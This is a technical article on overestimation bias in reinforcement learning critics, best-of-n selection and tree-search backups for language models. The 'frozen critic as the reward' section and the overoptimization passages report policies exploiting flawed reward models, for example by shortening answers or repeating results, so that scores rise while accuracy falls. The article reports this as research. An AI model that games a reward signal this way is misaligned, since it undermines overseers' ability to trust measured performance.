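The first inequality holds because, among small steps of a given length, a step along the critic's own gradient raises the critic's estimate the most. The last holds because a step along the true gradient likewise raises the true value the most. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not, on average, underestimate π_true. Together, the three inequalities imply that the critic's estimate for the policy updated with its gradient is at least as high as that policy's true value.

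The proof also requires a small enough step and rescales both gradients to the same length. Without the rescaling, the critic must be right on average for policies on the way from the old one towards π_true. The most important assumption is that the critic does not start out too low on average, because if it does, it can stay too low after the update. The proof also doesn't establish how large the overestimate is. One update may add very little, but that error enters the next target, the critic learns from that target, and the next policy update follows the critic.

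To measure the critic's overestimation, Fujimoto and colleagues trained DDPG for a million steps on Hopper and Walker2d, two simulated locomotion tasks. They averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes run under the current policy. The critic clearly overestimated the return on both tasks.

A further experiment on Hopper separates the effect of the policy from that of bootstrapping. With a fixed policy, the value estimates settled at similar levels whether the target networks updated slowly or immediately. When the policy was learning from the critic, immediate updates made the estimates diverge. Bootstrapping alone was therefore not enough to cause the divergence.

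### The lower of two critics

Double DQN helps little here, because the policy changes so slowly that the older copy of the network is nearly the same as the current one. Fujimoto and colleagues also tried two separate policies and critics, as in Double Q-learning. This reduced the overestimate but did not remove it, because the two critics learn from the same data and from each other's estimates.

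They settled on taking the lower of the two estimates:

y = r + γ min( Q_θ′1(s′,a′), Q_θ′2(s′,a′) )

*Clipped double Q-learning* computes the target from the smaller of two critics' estimates. The estimate from the critic that the policy is trained to maximize tends to be too high, so it serves as a rough upper bound on the other's. The full algorithm, TD3, also updates the policy less often than the critics and adds a little noise to the action in the target.

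Taking the lower of the two critics' estimates can lead to underestimation. In the earlier example of equally good actions, every action is worth 0 and both critics have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. With four actions, the first critic's highest estimate averages 1.03, and the second critic's estimate of the same action averages 0. The higher of these two estimates is the largest of five independent errors, which averages 1.16, so the lower averages 1.03 + 0 − 1.16 = −0.13.

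| Actions to choose from | First critic alone | Second critic alone | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.56 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0 | −0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0 | −0.13 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0 | −0.05 |

The underestimate is worst in the top row, where the critic's errors did not influence the action. Bootstrapping accumulates this error too. With four actions, γ = 0.95 and errors that never shrink, the total approaches −2.5, compared with +19.6 for the plain maximum. Real critics make overlapping errors, which reduces the underestimate but also weakens the protection against overestimation. With two identical critics, the overestimate would be 1.03 again.

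Fujimoto and colleagues consider underestimation far preferable to overestimation, because the policy avoids undervalued actions and so does not amplify the error. Their average returns over ten runs, shown in the table, mostly support this preference.

| Version | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the lower-of-two rule | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
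| With Double Q-learning instead | 9,434 | 1,774 | 3,100 | 2,446 |
| With Double DQN's remedy instead | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |

Dropping the rule reduced the return by 80% on Ant and by about 44% on Hopper and Walker2d. It did not reduce the return on HalfCheetah, where Double DQN's remedy scored best, even though it had overestimated about as much as DDPG in the Hopper and Walker2d measurements. Adding only the rule to the paper's tuned version of DDPG lowered the HalfCheetah score from 8,401 to 6,470.

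Researchers are still adjusting this balance. Gao, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the value errors of several methods on six control tasks. One extension of TD3 underestimated values markedly more than TD3 did on two of the tasks. The researchers also added occasional, mostly positive noise to the rewards of SAC, another widely used actor-critic method. SAC's scores fell on HalfCheetah and Ant but rose on Hopper, perhaps because inflated values made the agent explore more.

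### Language agents with a learned Q

A critic's score has no gradient with respect to text, because a token can't change by a small amount. A developer can still sample a message, score it with a critic, and make messages with high scores more likely. This update is REINFORCE with the critic's estimate in place of the observed return.

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains agents for conversations and web tasks this way. It treats a whole message as one action and learns two value functions from stored data, including conversations by older versions of the policy. It trains Q(s,a) towards r + γV(s′), and V(s) towards the average of Q over messages sampled from the current policy. The policy's reward for each message is Q − V.

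The method bootstraps from message to message, but V is an average, so no maximum appears. One forms anyway as the policy changes. Suppose there are four equally good messages and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 1. While the policy chooses evenly, V is right on average. Once it gives the top-rated message probability p and splits the rest evenly, V is too high by

1.03 × (4p − 1)/3

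on average. This is 0.62 at p = 0.7 and the full 1.03 at p = 1. The calculation holds the critic's errors fixed, whereas fresh conversations would gradually correct them.

As a safeguard, Zhou and colleagues train two copies of Q and V in ArCHer and use the lower values to compute the advantage. TD3 uses the lower value in the critic's target, which also limits the overestimation passed on through bootstrapping. ArCHer's copies share one language-model encoder and differ only in their final layers, so they probably make many of the same errors.

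When a critic is trained on a fixed dataset, no new conversations correct its errors. Zhou and colleagues warn that optimizing Q directly in this setting often causes severe overestimation. They tested several variants on Twenty Questions, where the agent loses a point for every turn without a correct guess. A policy trained to maximize the critic without constraint scored −20, the score for never finding the word. A policy trained with the same kind of critic but kept close to the messages in the data scored −14.1, and one that only imitated the data scored −16.8. These results are consistent with overestimation, but the comparison covers scores, not errors in the critic's value estimates.

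They also tried ordinary deep Q-learning with each token as an action, but could not get it to achieve anything on the tasks. An older method, CHAI, does use an explicit maximum. It samples candidate messages from a frozen model and uses the highest Q-value among them in the target.

A critic can also write its evaluation in words. In *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a language model predicts a short description of how the task will go after an action. The model bootstraps in text, because its training target combines the observed next step with the model's own description of what follows. It then turns its predictions into a critique, uses the critique to rewrite the action, and learns to produce the rewritten action directly.

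This method also does not pick the highest of several numbers. But Hong and colleagues expect that, as the rounds of rewriting increase, the action would approach the one the critic rates best. They use only one round, so the maximization is at most partial. An averaged copy of the model supplies the targets, and there is no second critic. If the model describes a plan that will fail too optimistically, the error can carry over to its description of the preceding step.

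Their ablation, NLQL, is closer to Q-learning because it samples several actions and trains the policy on the one with the highest value. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it succeeded on 29% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, compared with 42% for the main method. The main method's rewriting step can also propose actions that sampling would rarely find, so the gap does not show that NLQL chose overrated actions. The accuracy figures for the main critic don't show whether it is biased either. Its explained variance on held-out retail tasks was 0.33, but explained variance, as usually defined, stays the same when every prediction is too high by the same amount.

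### The soft maximum

Many methods for language models maximize the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before reinforcement learning. With the KL divergence as the penalty and β as its weight, the best achievable value of a state is

V(s) = β ln Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

This is a *soft maximum*. For very large β it is close to the reference model's average Q, and as β approaches zero it approaches the highest Q among the actions the reference model might take. Whether noise inflates it, as noise inflates an ordinary maximum, depends on which quantity is noisy.

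Suppose the estimates Q̂ are unbiased but contain errors. The formula is convex in Q, so by Jensen's inequality

E[ β ln Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q̂(s,a)/β) ] ≥ β ln Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/β)

For small independent errors with variance σ², the overestimate is about σ²/(2β) × (1 − Σ_a π*(a|s)²), where π* is the optimal policy under the penalty. The overestimate shrinks as β grows and is zero if one action has all the probability. As with the ordinary maximum, an error common to all actions adds no bias.

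Now suppose the rewards are exact, and a developer estimates the soft value from n answers sampled from the reference model. The logarithm is concave, so the inequality turns round:

E[ β ln (1/n) Σ_i exp(R_i/β) ] ≤ β ln E[ exp(R/β) ]

The soft maximum can be too high or too low on average, depending on what its inputs represent. Suppose β = 0.5 and there are two inputs, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. With equal weights, the soft maximum is 0 if both are 0, 1 if both are 1, and 0.717 if they differ, so it averages 0.608. If the inputs are noisy estimates of two actions that are both worth 0.5, the correct value is 0.5 and the average is too high by 0.108. If they are the exact rewards of two sampled answers, the correct value is 0.717 and the average is too low by 0.108.

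When success is rare, using too few samples can cause a much larger error. With a success rate of 10%, β = 0.1 and eight answers, the estimate averages 0.47 while the correct value is 0.77, mainly because 43% of the groups contain no success.

Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025), in *ShiQ*, start from the version with noisy estimates. They read the model's logits, the raw scores it gives to possible next tokens, as Q-values. In their first loss, the target for each token contains a soft maximum over the estimates for the next one, so it has both the upward bias and the bootstrapping to compound it. Their final loss works on the whole rest of the answer. For a single reward R at the end, it minimizes the square of

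R(x,y) − β ln[ π(y_t … |s_t) / π_ref(y_t … |s_t) ] − β[ v(s_t) − v_ref(s_t) ]

at every token t, where v is the log-sum-exp of the logits. The observed reward now anchors every position, and no later state's estimated value appears. Clavier and colleagues made this change for speed, since the first loss would carry the final reward back only one token per update. It also stops an inflated value from becoming the target for the token before. They avoid extra networks such as second critics, which would take too much memory.

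Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, leave the reference model unchanged and train a separate, often much smaller, model to guide it. From each partial answer, the reference model writes the rest, and the guide learns the distribution of the resulting rewards. If p is the learned probability of a correct answer after a given token, the method multiplies the reference model's probability for that token by

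1 − p + p exp(1/β)

and rescales the products to sum to 1. There is no bootstrapping, and the values to be learned stay the same throughout training. Random errors in p lower the corresponding Q on average, by the second inequality. Tokens with overrated p still get picked too often, which is a winner's curse in the output, but the reference model's actual results keep supplying the training labels.

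The derivation assumes that the token determines the next state, which is true when a model simply writes text but not when it calls a tool that fails at random. If the tool's outcome makes the reward 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the policy does, the value is 0.5. The formula gives 0.717 at β = 0.5 because it treats the tool's random outcome as something the policy could choose. This overestimate remains even when the reward distribution is known exactly, so it would affect tool-using agents however much data they had.

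| Method | Maximum over Q | Bootstrapping | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | Gradual, through the policy | Yes | Slow target networks |
| TD3 | Gradual, through the policy | Yes | Lower of two critics in the target |
| ArCHer | Gradual, through the policy | Yes, between messages | Lower of two critics in the advantage |
| Natural Language Actor-Critic | Partial, through rewriting | Yes, in text | Averaged copy for targets |
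| ShiQ, final loss | Soft, over tokens | No | Observed rewards |
| Q♯ | Soft, over sampled rewards | No | Observed rewards |

Such methods are still uncommon for language models, as the survey by Yang and colleagues indicated. The experiments with ArCHer and ShiQ used models of up to about 7 billion parameters, and those with Natural Language Actor-Critic used models of up to 32 billion. Q♯ guided a 70-billion-parameter model with a 1-billion-parameter critic.

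### A frozen critic as the reward

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, tested what happens when a policy maximizes the score from a fixed critic. They first trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO, using about 563,000 answers that a program had marked right or wrong. They then froze the critic and used its score for the last token of an answer as the only reward. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, the critic scored the correct one higher about 96% of the time.

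It also tended to score longer answers lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score among answers to the same problem with the same outcome. In an early run with the raw score as the reward, the policy's answers became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average score rose from 0.19 above the true success rate to 0.70 above it, while accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 percentage points, and was down 32 points at step 230.

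Four later runs subtracted a length correction of varying strength, defined as the spread of the correction relative to the gap in score between right and wrong answers. The starting policy solved 21.2% of the 2026 AIME problems.

| Strength of correction | Change in answer length | Best AIME accuracy | Final AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
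| 34% | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

The policy trained with the strongest correction briefly beat PPO trained on true labels, which peaked at 25.0%, but ended lowest of all. By step 250 it stated its result 68 times per answer on average, up from fewer than two. A developer watching only for inflated values would have missed the problem, because the critic's average score on the training problems stayed within 0.075 of the true success rate throughout the run.

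The critic's errors depended on answer length, which the policy controls, across problems. Random noise does not explain these results, because noise that is independent from answer to answer would favour long answers as often as short ones, giving the policy no consistent direction to follow. The errors were also present in ordinary answers, before the policy had begun to maximize the score. In maximization bias, by contrast, the estimates are right on average until something selects the highest. Changing the length correction also reversed the direction of the drift, as one would expect if the policy was following whatever dependence on length remained.

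A second critic with the same training would probably share the bias against length, so taking the lower of two scores would leave the incentive in place. Sampling more answers wouldn't remove a fixed error either. Li and colleagues instead gave a reward of 1 if the corrected score was above a threshold and 0 if it was below, so an answer that passed earned nothing more for a higher score.

With this reward, answer length stayed within 13% of its starting value for over 300 steps. Average accuracy on four benchmarks reached 41.1%, close to the 41.8% of PPO with true labels. Some exploitation still continued. The gap between the share of answers that earned the reward and the true success rate grew from at most one percentage point at the start to between 4.5 and 5.4 points by step 300. In a run that used true labels for a random half of the answers, the gap ended at 1.3 points.

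## Picking the best of n answers by score

A developer can also maximize a scorer's output without training the policy. In *best-of-n* selection, the system scores a handful of finished answers and picks the one with the highest score.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes a procedure in which a language model independently writes n answers to the same prompt. A reward model, usually a language model trained to predict which answers people prefer or which are correct, scores each answer. The system returns the highest-scoring answer and discards the rest.

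Three of the four conditions for a compounding maximization bias hold here. The scores contain errors that differ from answer to answer, the system picks the highest score, and anyone who treats that score as a measure of quality is using the same estimate to choose the answer and to evaluate it. A reward model usually gives the same text the same score every time, so scoring an answer twice does not reduce the error. The fourth condition, feedback into learning, fails because the winning score is not used as a training target and neither the policy nor the reward model changes between prompts. The overestimate on one prompt therefore does not affect the next, unless the chosen answers become training data.

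### The size of the overstatement

Suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each score equals the quality plus an independent normal error with standard deviation e. The scores then have variance σ² = s² + e², of which a fraction h² = s²/σ² comes from quality.

On average, the highest of n scores lies σκₙ above the mean, where κₙ is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws (1.03 for four, 1.77 for sixteen). Given its score, an answer's expected quality is

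E[quality | score] = mean + h² (score − mean)

so the winner's true quality lies h²σκₙ above the mean, and its score exceeds its quality by

(1 − h²) σκₙ

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) derive the same formula for systems that choose among edits to their own instructions. They point out that the true gain follows the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the selected parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

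The table works this out for s = e = 1, where half the variance in the scores is noise.

| Answers sampled | Winner's score above the mean | Winner's true quality above the mean | True quality with an exact scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.77 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

With 16 answers, the highest-scoring one has a score of 2.50 but a true quality of only 1.25. Noise also lowers the quality of the selected answer, so the noisy scorer needs 100 answers to match the quality an exact scorer gets from 16.

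Given only these scores, the top-scoring answer is still the best choice on average, because expected quality rises with the score at the same rate, h², for every answer. The Bayesian correction that Smith and Winkler proposed would halve the top answer's lead over the mean, which corrects the estimate of that answer's quality without changing which answer is picked.

The forecast matters when a decision depends on it. Jacobson and colleagues' system draws one batch of answers, and draws a second only if the expected improvement in the top score, measured as a percentile, justifies the cost and the waiting time. In the example above, half of any further rise in the top score is noise, so a rule that weighs raw score against cost would draw more answers than the gain in quality justifies.

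Best-of-n can pick the best answer even when the scores themselves are wrong. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all answers correctly is optimal for best-of-n, because the highest-scoring answer in any set of candidates is then also the one with the highest true quality. For policy gradients, it also matters how far apart the scores are. Razin and colleagues compressed the scores of a perfect ranker so that they barely differed between likely answers. A model trained on these scores with RLOO improved more slowly than with reward models that ranked answers less accurately but spaced their scores further apart.

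### When more answers make the result worse

In the normal example, quality keeps rising with n, but with real reward models it often doesn't. The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores as true quality. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's preferences between pairs of answers, and then picked answers by the smaller models' scores.

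As n grew, true quality first rose and then fell, while the scores kept climbing. The curve for true quality followed

R = d(α − βd), with d² = ln n − (n−1)/n

where d measures how far selection has moved the output from the original policy, and α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. That is a smaller extrapolation than it sounds, since d only goes from 2.4 to 3.2. Larger reward models and more training comparisons both gave better results.

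They also noted that independent normal noise can't explain the fall, because expected quality would then keep rising with the score. The labels contained no noise either, because the large model's preferred answer always counted as the better one. The fall must therefore have come from some other kind of error.

The answer with the top score may not be the best choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose the qualities of two answers come from the same distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation s = 1. The first answer has a score of 1.5 with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and the second has a score of 2.5 with an error of standard deviation 2. Their expected qualities are 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 and 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, so the answer with the higher score has the lower expected quality.

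This becomes a serious problem when the poor answers are the ones with noisy scores. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, the right ones tend to win in small samples and the wrong ones in large samples. For normal scores with means μ and standard deviations σ, the two top scores draw level at roughly

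n* = exp[ (μ_right − μ_wrong)² / (2(σ_wrong − σ_right)²) ]

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviation for right answers is 1, n* is about 260 when the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.3 and about 270,000 when it is 1.2. The formula is rough, and accuracy can start to fall well before n*, but the formula explains why one reward model fails at a few hundred answers while a very similar one never seems to fail.

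Yano and colleagues used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but wrong answers' scores often varied more. As n grew, best-of-n accuracy rose slowly, levelled off or declined, while the chance that at least one of the n answers was right rose quickly.

The shape of the error distribution also matters. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) works out the consequences when quality is bounded. In all but the last row of the table, it also assumes that the errors are independent of quality.

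| Errors in the score | True quality as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed, such as Student's t | Eventually returns to the average of a random answer |
| Normal, but largest for the worst answers | Can end up below a random answer |

When the errors in the score have heavy tails, an extreme score is far more likely to come from a huge error than from a good answer, so the very highest scores carry almost no information about quality. The resulting decline in quality may not appear until n is very large. In simulations with a mildly heavy tail (a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom), quality was still rising at n = 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. Quality that rises up to the largest n tested can therefore still fall at larger n.

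Gui and colleagues found that such failures are rare in public data with up to 32 answers per prompt. They looked at 65 combinations of a reward model and a task, covering mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and code. In 59 of them, answers with scores in the top eighth were correct at least as often as answers in the whole pool. All six exceptions were in code. With one reward model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers was 17 percentage points less accurate than choosing an answer at random. Capping n at a value chosen on separate data raised accuracy by 9.2 points on the six exceptions but by only 0.85 points over all 65 combinations.

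Ordinary accuracy figures can hide these failures because best-of-n uses only the highest scores. With n = 64, the winner comes from the top 1% of scores nearly half the time. Still, in these data, the share of pairs a reward model ranked correctly was about as good as a statistic based only on the top scores at predicting where limiting n would help.

### Errors that fresh data repeats

A double estimator corrects an inflated score when the noise is independent. In the worked case with sixteen answers, the winner's score from a second reward model trained on separate data would average 1.25, the correct value.

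Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show why it fails when the model is misspecified, meaning that even unlimited data would leave it wrong. Let R(x,t) be the predicted minus the true value of option t in situation x. If π̂ is the rule that chooses the options and an independently trained model evaluates it, the estimate is too high by

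E[ Σ_t π̂(t|x) R(x,t) ]

The bias is the average error over the options that the rule chooses. Errors from noise in the second dataset average out because the choice did not depend on them. A systematic error appears in both models, so if the rule favors options that one model scores too high, the other model scores those options too high as well.

Their example has no noise. An option is a number t between 0 and 1, and its true value rises in a straight line from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 0.99, then drops back to 0 at t = 1. The model is a straight line through the origin, fitted to unlimited data spread evenly over t. It has a slope of 0.995 and explains 96% of the variance in the true values. But its highest prediction is 0.995 at t = 1, where the true value is 0. Fitting a second model to fresh data would give the same line.

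The example carries over to best-of-n if t stands for some feature of an answer, such as its length, that improves the answer up to a point. The following averages come from drawing n answers with t spread evenly and picking the one with the highest score.

| Answers sampled | Winner's score | Winner's true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.10 |

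As n grows, quality rises and then falls, as in the measurements of Gao and colleagues, even though every score is a fixed, noiseless function of the answer. Answers from the region where the reward model is wrong rarely appear when n is small but almost always appear when n is large. A low average error therefore offers little protection. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs a case in which best-of-n falls short of the best achievable policy by at least 0.17 ε√n, where ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on ordinary answers. In the normal example, by contrast, the loss from noise grows only about as fast as √(ln n).

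Bastani and colleagues also simulated the assignment of refugees to cities, using an artificial population in which no assignment could produce higher employment than a random one. The usual method, which uses predictive models both to choose assignments and to evaluate them, gave estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for the real problem, made with similar methods, range from 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues favour using observed outcomes of the chosen options instead. The equivalent for best-of-n is to have people or tests check a sample of the winning answers.

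### Pessimistic selection

If a reward model is least reliable on unusual answers, a developer can penalize answers for being unusual. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the policy. On answers unlike those, the network's prediction error is larger, and the method subtracts a multiple of it from the score:

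adjusted score = reward-model score − λ × prediction error

The idea resembles the Bayesian correction for unequal noise, which also lowers the least certain scores. It reverses an exploration technique that gives an agent a bonus for reaching states that a network predicts badly.

Yu and colleagues tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH-Hard). They trained the small network on GSM8K only. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

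| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BBH-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |
| Both | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. The reward model's activations seem to matter, because a version of the penalty that predicted the output of a random network ended at 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the original at the same strength.

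In the other two columns, the best method did not use the reward model's score at all and picked the most typical-looking answer, so part of the benefit may come from favoring familiar formats. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer that lacked the required format first among 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. The penalty also can't correct a scoring error that affects ordinary answers, such as the bias toward short answers in Li and colleagues' frozen critic.

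### Exact checkers

With an exact checker, e = 0 and h² = 1, so the overstatement formula gives zero. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* measured the effect of making an exact checker less exact by flipping a fixed share of its verdicts at random. It used 512 GSM8K questions with 32 answers each, from a model that was right 20.9% of the time.

| Method of selection | Accuracy, best of 32 |
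|---|---|
| Exact checker | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| Majority vote, no checker | 45.5% |
| 30% flipped | 28.7% |
| 50% flipped | 21.1% |

The exact checker picked a correct answer on 77.2% of the questions, the highest possible share because the rest had no correct answer among the 32. When one in ten of its verdicts was flipped, at least one answer passed on nearly every question, but the returned answer was correct only 53% of the time.

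A pass is weakest evidence on the hardest questions. If a share p of the answers is right, and the checker passes wrong answers at rate a and fails right ones at rate b, then the probability that an answer that passes is right is

p(1−b) / [ p(1−b) + (1−p)a ]

according to the analysis in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). With a = b = 0.1, this is 90% when half the answers are right and 16% when one in fifty is. It does not depend on n. Once some answer is almost sure to pass, further samples bring no improvement, unlike in the normal example, where a higher score is always better evidence.

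An exact checker is exact only about what it checks, and a correct final number can follow from faulty reasoning.

### Training on the winners

Developers sometimes fine-tune the model on the selected answers, so that it learns to write in one attempt the kind of answer that previously had to be picked from sixteen. Meta did this with its Llama 2 chat models in 2023. The model trains on the text of the winning answer but not on its inflated score, whereas in Q-learning the inflated number itself becomes the training target. The effect on the model depends on the kind of error in the score.

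In the worked case, where s = e = 1 and n = 16, suppose the model learns to produce answers exactly like the winners. If the errors are pure luck, for instance because each answer went to a different human rater, the model can't learn to reproduce them. Its new answers are truly better by 1.25, and fresh ratings of them also average 1.25. That is less than a developer who expected 2.50 hoped for, but the model has improved and has inherited no overestimate.

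A second round of selection improves quality less than the first because the first-round winners differ less in quality than the original answers did (a standard deviation of about 0.80 instead of 1), while the noise is as large as before. The top score now exceeds the average by 2.27, but the true gain is 0.89, so noise accounts for 61% of the apparent gain, up from half in the first round.

If the errors come from a fixed reward model and depend on features that the policy can copy, such as length or a confident tone, the policy learns those features along with the quality. Its ordinary answers then score 2.50 higher than before but are 1.25 better. The reward model now overrates the typical answer as it previously overrated the winning one, and scoring new samples with the same reward model will not reveal the error. Further rounds push the policy towards whatever the reward model overrates,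 as does reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model.

An exact checker keeps wrong answers out of the training set, but the examples that remain come mostly from problems the model can already solve. With sixteen attempts per problem, a problem the model solves half the time almost always yields a correct answer to train on, while one it solves 1% of the time does so in 15% of cases.

Picking the best answer by score would reproduce the full loop of Q-learning only if the winning scores also became training labels, for example for the next reward model or for a critic. That model would learn to score similar answers at 2.50, and the next maximum would be taken over scores that were already too high.

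## Search guided by estimated values

Best-of-n scores answers only after the model has finished them. A search also scores partial answers and uses the scores to choose which ones the model continues. Estimated values therefore influence each answer many times, and some searches also use the values of later steps to update those of earlier ones, as Q-learning does.

### Beam search and tree search

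In *step-level beam search*, the model writes K candidates for the first step of a solution, a verifier scores them, and the search keeps the b candidates with the highest scores and permanently discards the rest. The model then writes K/b continuations of each remaining candidate, which makes K candidates again, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

Two kinds of verifier are common. An *outcome value model* estimates the probability that a partial solution will lead to a correct answer. A *process reward model* scores each step on whether it is correct in itself. The verifier can also be a language model that writes a reason along with its score, as in *Language Models can Self-Improve at State-Value Estimation for Better Search* (2025).

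Monte Carlo tree search keeps its candidates in a tree, so it can return to a branch it has neglected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides each round into four phases:

1. Selection: the search walks down from the root until it reaches a leaf, at each node choosing the step a with the highest Q(s,a) + c P(s,a) √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a)). Here Q is the current value estimate, P is the language model's probability for the step, N counts visits, and c is a constant. The second term favours likely steps that the search has rarely tried.
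2. Expansion: the model writes several possible next steps from the leaf.
3. Evaluation: the model completes the answer and a checker scores the result. Many searches skip this and let a value model score the unfinished answer.
4. Backup: the result travels up the path to the root and updates the value estimates along the way.

Selection maximizes over noisy estimates only to decide where to search next. Whether the estimates become inflated depends mainly on the backup rule.

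### One tree, two backup rules

A tree of depth 3 with four branches at every node has 64 leaves. In this example, every leaf has a true value of 0, so the root's true value is also 0 under any policy. A value model scores each leaf with an independent normal error of standard deviation 1. The table compares two rules, one that gives each node the highest value among its children and one that gives it their average.

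| Node | Leaves below it | Average estimate, maximum rule | Average estimate, averaging rule | Standard deviation, averaging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | – | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One level up | 4 | 1.03 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two levels up | 16 | 1.77 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Root | 64 | 2.34 | 0 | 0.125 |

The maximum rule takes a maximum at every level, but all the maxima run over the same 64 leaf scores, so the root value is the highest of those scores. It is exactly as inflated as the score chosen by best-of-64 selection. The inflation is less than three times 1.03, or 3.09, which is what the earlier Q-learning calculation would give here because every level added fresh errors.

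Real searches don't average evenly, because selection sends more visits to branches that look good. Suppose the value model gives a particular leaf the same score every time, and half the visits at each node go to the child with the highest value. The root estimate then averages about 0.62. It rises to about 1.2 if that child gets 70% of the visits, and returns to 2.34 if it gets all of them. Averaging over visits reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

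If each visit instead generates a new completion of the answer and records the actual outcome, the root estimate averages 0 no matter how the search distributes its visits, because each outcome is new, as in a policy gradient without a critic.

Even when the root estimate is right on average, choosing the best-looking of the root's four branches can still favor an overestimated one, which is known as the winner's curse. When visits are spread evenly, the estimate for the best-looking branch is 0.26 too high. If half the variance of the errors is shared by all leaves under the same top branch, perhaps because a wrong approach looks plausible throughout, the overestimate rises to 0.75.

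Averaging has a different problem, which is that it underestimates the value of the best choice when the branches differ in value. Suppose the scores are exact, one leaf is worth 1 and the other 63 are worth 0. The best choice earns 1, and the maximum rule gives that value, but an even average gives 0.016.

Coulom's *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006) measured the errors of the maximum and the mean in a program that played Go on a small board. It compared each estimate with the value the program reached after twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the maximum was 37.0 points too high on average and the mean was 3.3 points too low. After 262,144 simulations, the maximum was 0.25 points too high and the mean was 0.58 points too low. The mean had the smaller squared error up to 32,768 simulations, and the maximum did from 65,536 on. Coulom's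 program used a mixture of the two that shifted towards the maximum as simulations accumulated. *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2019) also proposes a compromise, a power mean with one coefficient that sets how close the backup is to the maximum.

### The rules that published searches use

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go, averages its neural network's value estimates during search. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* that the network's errors tend to cancel when averaged over a large subtree, while the minimax rule of traditional chess programs carries the largest errors to the root.

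Searches built around language models follow no common rule. Most entries in the table come from the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions are AlphaZero and LE-MCTS. *Ensembling Large Language Models with Process Reward-Guided Tree Search* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced LE-MCTS, a search that combines several language models.

| Search | Main use | Value of a node after backup |
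|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Board games | Average over visits |
| ReST-MCTS* | Mathematics, science | Average of the children, weighted by visits |
| Agent-R | Agent tasks | Average final reward over visits |
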